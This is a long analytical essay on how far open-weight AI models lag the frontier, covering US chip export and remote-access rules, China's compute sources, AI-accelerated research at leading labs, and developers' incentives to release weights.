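Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse H200 exports to China. That month, it began allowing case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000. At the time, Congress was considering limits on renting chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington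 was sending mixed signals about its aims.

The May 2026 guidance settled whether the 2023 license requirement still applied, which had been unclear for a year. The uncertainty came from the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that data centers could keep using chips they had already received.

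### The rule on overseas data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Japan that it could not legally import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, as The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported.

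The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing they will go to a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Chip sellers and data centers have to apply, not the Chinese labs that rent the chips.

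The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. BIS adds together data centers networked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between linked sites. A lab could still rent smaller blocks at unconnected sites, but 750 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025.

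Known rental deals are much larger than the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, about 45 times the threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in Indonesia, about seven times the threshold.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This penalty matters most to providers that want to keep buying Nvidia chips. Recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are exempt. A company like ByteDance could therefore run its recommendations on overseas chips and use more of its chips in China to train models.

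The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

### Imports, rental, smuggling and domestic chips

Chinese companies can import chips, rent them abroad, smuggle them or buy Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these sources together provide the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies share that total, whereas OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

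Smuggling probably supplies a large part of China's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, based on indictments and news investigations. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the paper's central estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade data also suggest large hidden flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

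*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity.

No direct count of rented chips exists, but other estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally, through imports and domestic production. Subtracting these and 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 900,000 for overseas rental. Smuggling and rental would then supply slightly more than half of China's compute. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) considers a similar share, "almost half",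 probable. The two routes can overlap. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, and is suspected of smuggling some chips into China.

| Route | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, through 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggling, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Overseas rental | very roughly 900,000 |
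| H200 imports that the January 2026 rule could allow | up to 1 million |
| Domestic production in 2026 | about 250,000 |

The last two rows come from the think tank IFP (2026), which estimated in March that the H200 rule could give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could produce that year. The figure of one million H200s is the most the rule could allow, not a count of deliveries. A million H200s would roughly replace all the computing power China rents abroad, though they are a generation older than the Blackwell chips in many overseas data centers. The effect of the November rule therefore depends partly on how many H200 licenses BIS grants.

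China's AI chip production is limited by more than the number of chips its factories can print. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of their core processors a year. IFP's much lower figure probably reflects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that each finished chip needs.

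Rental seems to have mattered more to Moonshot than these national totals suggest. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes reporting by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot was looking in July for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, which would be significantly larger than K3.

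### If Moonshot takes twice as long

Moonshot expects to take twelve months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it loses all access to overseas computing power, anonymous sources told Reuters, according to The Business Times. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. Losing all access is the worst case, since BIS could still grant licenses and Moonshot could still rent computing power below the threshold.

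Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if every new model comes out as close to the frontier as the last. As in the earlier calculation for K3, the average is L + I/2, where L is the lag on release day and I is the time until the next release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, L is 2.1 months.

| Time between releases | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days (K3 to K3.1 Pro) | 3.7 months | 5.4 months |
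| 6 months | 5.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 12 months | 8.1 months | 14.1 months |

Doubling the interval from six months to twelve adds three months to the average lag. Upgrades between major releases would reduce that increase, as K3.1 Pro did. If Kimi K4 came out on July 1, 2027, almost eight months after K3.1 Pro, and no other open-weight model set a record in the meantime, the lag would average six months and peak at about ten.

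But the table may understate how far behind Moonshot would fall after a delay. If Moonshot needed the extra six months just to finish the model it would otherwise have released on time, that model would come out 8.1 months behind the frontier instead of 2.1, and the wait for the next one would start from that larger gap.

Other labs could shorten the wait. If two labs each released a model every twelve months, six months apart, and each model was 2.1 months behind on release, the average lag would still be 5.1 months. But the second lab would have to come equally close to the frontier, and the most likely Chinese candidates, such as Z.ai, face the same rule.

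American developers can still buy the chips. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, so the lag that day would have been slightly less than six months even without any Chinese models. If American companies can keep releasing models about that close, the overall lag should stay well below the 14 months in the table.

### How much the controls could widen the gap

In the lag formula, a follower that loses half its compute falls another 3.3 months behind, the same as if it lost half its saving from distillation. Losing a third of its compute would add about two months, and losing three quarters would add 6.7 months. These are one-time increases if the follower's remaining compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. If the follower's compute stopped growing, the lag would increase by 6.7 months every year.

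*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That lag would be consistent with a lab like Moonshot losing much of its compute, but not with growth stopping completely for several years.

Early reactions suggest that the rule is having an effect. Even before BIS issued it, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Since then, companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, and banks have put related loans on hold, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of research by SemiAnalysis. Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent between the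 end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times. If American labs rent the chips that Chinese labs give up, the leaders' advantage in compute will grow by more than the amount Chinese labs lose.

Earlier export controls did not stop Chinese labs from catching up, as skeptics can point out, but those controls had large gaps. Chinese labs could legally rent the best chips abroad, and many restricted chips reached China anyway. Kimi K3, released after almost four years of restrictions, was only 95 days behind. This shows that Chinese labs could keep up under these controls, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the US closed the most important gap in them. The lag might also have been shorter without any controls.

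A shortage of chips also gives labs a reason to use them more efficiently. Z.ai says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, GLM-5.4 partly makes up for the delay of GLM-5.5, though American labs can adopt published designs too.

Controls also push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* argues. Domestic supply may still grow too slowly to keep up with American labs. SMIC's advanced capacity was due to grow by a third in 2027. Even if better designs and higher yields doubled the computing power from each wafer, the total computing power it produces would grow only about 2.7-fold, compared with fourfold for the leading American labs' compute. SMIC could make up the difference for a while by giving AI chips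 a larger share of its capacity, if enough memory is available.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train models in China and serve customers from data centers overseas. Open-weight developers can also let other companies serve their models. Moonshot, for example, could then use more of its own chips for training, though it would lose revenue.

The biggest uncertainty is enforcement. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Shell companies could also weaken the new rule, because it depends on what sellers know about their customers. The policy could change again, since BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and has reversed or reinterpreted its chip policy several times since 2025. But BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security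 Council directed the rule, so it seems to have support well beyond the bureau. Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to add restrictions.

Any effect will take time to appear. Existing providers have until mid-February to comply, and a model started then would take perhaps three months to train. Much of the performance of models released before about May 2027 will therefore come from chips that Chinese labs rented before the deadline, so a steady lag in early 2027 would not show that the controls had failed. The delay to GLM-5.5 in November 2026 also came too early to show that they had worked.

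## Will AI that does AI research extend the leaders' advantage?

So far, labs have used additional chips for bigger training runs and more experiments. If AI can do the research too, labs can also use those chips to run more AI researchers. A lab with ten times its rival's compute could run ten times as many, and if it also had the better model, each would get more done. The gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. Anson Ho of Epoch AI called this a "wildcard" in April 2026, and thought the gains were small at the time but would probably matter much more within a few years.

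### When the advantage compounds

A simple model treats research output as the square root of labor times experiment compute, so that both matter equally. If a follower has half the leader's researchers and a tenth of its compute, its output is √(0.5 × 0.1), or 22 percent of the leader's. If AI takes over nearly all the labor, labor also depends on compute, so the follower's labor drops to a tenth of the leader's and its output to 10 percent.

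That loss happens once. The advantage compounds only if each improvement helps the lab reach the next one sooner. Better methods let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency raises research output 1.41-fold if it doubles the AI labor and experiment compute stays fixed. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Extra work for each further doubling | Time for the first four doublings |
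|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 6, 5.1, 4.3 and 3.7 months |
| 1.41 times as much | 6 months each |
| twice as much | 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months |

Progress speeds up only in the first case. If greater efficiency also halved the cost of experiments, research output would double each time, and progress in the third case would be steady instead of slowing down.

Methods that work better at scale make compounding less likely, because a lab that improves its methods without adding chips gets less out of them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. Companies probably measure progress every few months, so their figures include little of the benefit from larger training runs.

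### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

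Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

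To double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra works through the steps in a personal capacity:

1. Compute is not growing any faster, so methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Under the square-root model, this takes four to nine times as much labor.
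3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the lab needs roughly ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result, but harder evidence suggests a smaller gain. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

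In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous critic doubts that AI labor caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same one-time benefit from large-scale RL at a later date. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument, since progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived.

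Followers can scale up RL too, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a benefit from RL should reach them after a delay. But if the benefit comes from running huge numbers of AI systems that do research, they cannot match it without the chips to do the same.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model on the same set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training.

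The loss here is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave in advance to each token in the test text. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39 and one of 50 percent gives 0.69, so lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

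METR's own estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary. METR also found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note on December 5, it suggested this was because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

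OpenAI's earlier models fit this explanation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4o only 127. OpenAI could have gained mainly from RL before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, without its overall progress changing much.

People may also have done most of the research behind the drop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, much of the drop came from delayed human work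 and larger training runs. Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and that the decline sped up less clearly than OpenAI's.

The measurement has weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Raschka would like to see the data plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. The drop is good evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

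### How soon AI could take over the research

Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI does. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

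In METR's *Notes* in February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simple model that gives a later date, with AI doing 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. The forecast came nine months before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. If the forecast is right, followers' human researchers will still matter for several years, which limits how much the leaders gain from running more AI researchers.

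Recent forecasts underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### What faster research would do to the lag

Under the lag formula, faster progress at the frontier does not necessarily leave followers more months behind. In the earlier example, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold saving from imitation. The leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from chips and threefold from methods, and the lag is about six months. If AI that does research doubles the leader's pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, effective compute grows 144-fold a year, including a 36-fold gain from methods.

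| How the new methods spread | Lag | Score gap compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| to the follower after 3 months | 4 months | 1.5 times as large |
| to the follower after 6 months | 7 months | 2.3 times as large |
| not at all, after one year | 9 months | 3.1 times as large |
| not at all, after two years | 15 months | 5.2 times as large |

The first two rows give the levels at which the gap settles. In the last two, the follower keeps its old pace, so the lag grows by six months every year. The score gap widens in every case because each month of lag represents more progress. Whether the lag in months grows depends on how quickly the leader's discoveries reach other labs. In this example, the lag stays the same if they take about five months.

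### Models that labs keep to themselves

A lab can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. During that time, rivals cannot train on its answers or have it write their code. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published that July. Selected organizations got access 42 days later, on April 7, and the general public got Claude Fable 5 after 105 days, on June 9.

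Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier in early December. If the models the leaders were using themselves were still 42 to 105 days ahead of that frontier, Kimi was about four and a half to six and a half months behind those models.

Outsiders can also miss an acceleration when companies keep models private. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump may explain part of that speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace matched METR's graph quite well.

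A lab that withholds a model loses the revenue it would earn from selling access to it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. Both companies released stronger models in September. A lab would give up that revenue for much longer only if it expected a lot from its private research.

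### Followers have AI researchers too

Open-weight developers can use their own models for research, and anyone can download the best open-weight models and run as many copies as their chips allow. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests how well models write kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Good kernels make experiments faster and cheaper, which matters most to labs that are short of chips. K3 was much weaker on the hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 may therefore help more with running experiments than with working out new ideas.

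Followers might start using AI to improve AI some months after the leaders, with AI researchers about as good as those the leaders started with. But they would still have fewer AI researchers than the leaders, and if progress compounds, a constant lag in months will mean a growing gap in capability.

Discoveries also leak, whether a person or an AI made them. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it said its redactions of METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Secrecy may protect the leaders' advantage better if the gains from AI-driven research come from hundreds of small improvements, because a rival that learns of one gets only a small part of the benefit.

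The public record does not yet show the leaders as a group pulling away. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), compared with 16 for Z.ai, 14 for OpenAI and just under 14 for Moonshot. Anthropic was improving faster than both Chinese labs, but OpenAI was not. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been, and it was released a year after the date METR gives for the start of Anthropic's acceleration.

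## Will the strongest developers keep releasing weights?

Compute, data, distillation and AI-driven research determine how good a model each developer can build. The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on which developers release their models' weights. The open-weight frontier is the best model whose weights anyone has released, so one company's decision can change the lag by months even if no developer's ability to train models has changed.

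### The gap without Chinese releases

In Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model came from a Chinese company. If Chinese companies had not released their weights, the best would have been Amazon's Ergo.

| Models counted | Best open-weight model | Progress Index | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days | 31 points |
| all except Chinese ones | Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days | 45 points |

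The lag would have been almost six months instead of three. On November 30, it would probably have been even longer, because Amazon did not publish Ergo until December 1. When it announced Ergo, Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of coding agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3 percent, Ergo 46.2, the French company Mistral's Large 4 30.1, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 12.9, and Meta's Muse Spark Open 5.1.

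If Moonshot alone had stopped releasing weights, open models might have fallen back almost as far as if every Chinese developer had stopped, since Amazon's Ergo beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison. Amazon did not include the newer GLM-5.4. The size of the setback would also have depended on the kind of work. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 percent and Moonshot's Kimi 58.6, though these tasks may favor a model that Amazon built for such work. On a public test of scientific computing, Kimi led by 35.7 to 21.3.

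The comparison assumes that American companies would have behaved the same way without Chinese competition, but they might not have. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* described some of them as scrambling to respond to China's open models. Without that pressure, Amazon might have kept Ergo closed, which would have made the lag longer than 177 days.

If Chinese labs stopped publishing now, the gap would widen gradually because people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas publishing a strong model can narrow it immediately. If the labs published nothing after December 3 and the best American open-weight model stayed 177 days behind the frontier, Kimi's lag would grow by a day every day until an American open-weight model matched it. That would happen around February 25, 2027, 177 days after Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level on September 1.

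### Companies that changed course

Meta was the leading open-weight developer in July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1 405B. In an essay that month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing models would not undercut Meta's business because the company did not rely on selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

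In October, Meta partly reversed itself again by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The model has 816 billion parameters and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), extra safety training and a license with limited commercial terms. But Meta withheld a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta has published no scores for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell how much closer its release would have brought open-weight models to the frontier.

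Baidu moved from closed to open-weight models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had defended closed models in 2024. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would release the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models, and it did so that June.

OpenAI's shift toward open weights has covered only weaker models. After R1's release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025 it released the weights of two gpt-oss models, but two days later it released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models lists nothing from OpenAI after gpt-oss.

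Alibaba changed course the fastest. Since 2024 it had published many of its Qwen models but kept the largest, which it calls Max, closed. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). It released them on August 13, the first weights it had published for a Max model, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

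Three months later, Alibaba again kept its top model closed, launching Qwen4-Max on November 16 as a paid service only (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba said the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, and said it would publish smaller Qwen4 models (Сизов, 2026, *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*). If Qwen4-Max was also better overall than every closed model older than Fable 5.2, publishing its weights would have cut the lag on December 3 from 93 days to 24. That is the best case, since a lead in coding may not extend to other work.

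Meanwhile, more US companies have started releasing weights. In July, Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, with 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

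The main publishers of open-weight models have already changed once without a lasting jump in how far those models lag behind closed ones. Meta made four of the eight models on Lambert's timeline for 2023 and 2024, and Chinese companies made nine of the ten listed since then. One developer's withdrawal does little to widen the gap if another developer's open models are almost as good.

The danger is that several developers stop releasing weights at the same time. If five developers could each hold the lag near three months, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of closing its models in the next year, the chance of all five closing would be only 0.2 percent. But in December 2026, only Moonshot had released the weights of a model that close to the frontier. The decisions are also not independent, because a serious cyberattack or a new Chinese regulation could lead many companies to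 close their models at once.

### What a developer gains and loses

Releasing weights is a cheap way for a little-known lab to win users. Axios reported that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace of hundreds of models for developers, were all Chinese and open-weight. A strong open-weight model can also help a lab raise money, and probably helps it recruit researchers who want others to use their work.

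Releasing weights also lets other companies provide computing power that the developer lacks. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3, but it could still publish the weights and let others serve the model. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) describes this as turning outsiders' computing power into a competitive advantage.

The disadvantage is that those companies also collect the customers' money. The problem is worse for large models, because few customers have the hardware to run them. The full version of Qwen3.8 needs at least two servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, so most people who want it have to pay Alibaba or another host.

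Suppose outside hosts would handle 60 percent of a published model's use. The developer would keep 40 percent, so total use would have to grow 2.5-fold to leave its own sales unchanged. If the hosts paid it a fifth of their revenue, total use would have to grow 1.9-fold. Competition among hosts may also push down the price. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to Willison, a third less than it charged for K3. That could reflect competition from hosts already serving K3, or from OpenAI, which charged the same $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

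Developers now write licenses to recover some of this income. Alibaba published many Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows almost any commercial use. The Qwen3.8 license is stricter:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently.
- A company that sells access to models or AI work assistants needs Alibaba's permission if its group's revenue over twelve months exceeds $50 million.

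Moonshot's license for K3 has similar conditions with different thresholds. A large host therefore has to negotiate with the developer, which can ask for a share of the revenue. Such licenses restrict what people can do with the weights, but they may make releasing weights more profitable and so more likely to continue.

Companies that sell other products have less need to charge for their models. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models partly because people who customize AI need chips. Amazon says customers asked for open weights because they wanted control over their AI, but it also sells its open-weight model, Ergo, through its cloud service. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the fastest version of Ergo runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard version. Customers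 who choose Ergo over Claude or GPT for its flexibility may still rent Amazon's hardware.

This incentive does not guarantee that a company will publish its best model. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and designs chips, yet it withheld Qwen4-Max. It may have judged that a model able to compete with Claude would earn more as an exclusive service, but it has not said so.

### Have Chinese labs run short of money?

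In mid-2026, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would be the first to have trouble raising money, "as soon as later this year". He expected the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later. He wrote in Interconnects that users, companies and governments may want open models, but that economics alone determines who supplies them.

By early December, there was little sign of such trouble at Moonshot, the lab that mattered most. It had raised $3.5 billion in July, either after it announced Kimi K3 or shortly before, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The clearest hint of strain was a dispute with a shareholder, which executives were trying to settle before the listing, according to a headline linked in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Such a dispute is weak evidence about whether new investors are willing to buy.

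Lambert's forecast is still plausible. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than twice their revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, so both need investors or much higher sales. Public shareholders may press a company to stop giving away its best product. Lambert also gave only the earliest date at which he expected trouble.

If funding tightened in December 2026, the first weaker models would appear between March and September 2027 on his timetable. The US rule on overseas data centers should start to affect Chinese models in the same period. Labs may release their next models late because they can't raise money or because they can't rent chips, so a slowdown then would not by itself confirm his forecast.

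Alibaba and Meta could keep training large models even if outside funding became scarce, because they have other profitable businesses. But both now keep their strongest models closed. If the independent Chinese labs ran out of money, the open-weight frontier would therefore depend heavily on Amazon, Nvidia and whichever wealthy companies resumed releasing the weights of their strongest models.

### What governments want

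In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was committed to open-source AI and to spreading it around the world. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that, as far as he knew, no senior Chinese leader had addressed the subject publicly before. He suggested an economic motive, winning users first and profits later, as China has done with cars and solar panels.

Xi's speech makes a sudden Chinese ban on releasing weights less likely, but it does not require companies to release their best models. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max four months later. Lambert also took the speech as a sign that the Chinese government did not consider current models very dangerous, and expected it to act if it saw a serious risk.

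The US government has mostly considered limiting the use of Chinese models. In 2025, according to Axios reporting that Lambert quotes, officials discussed several measures:

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license.
- The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
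- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, The Record reported.

None of these measures would remove weights from the internet, so they would not directly change the worldwide lag. But they would immediately affect the companies they covered. On December 3, for example, a federal contractor that could not use Chinese models would have faced Ergo's lag of 177 days instead of Kimi's 93.

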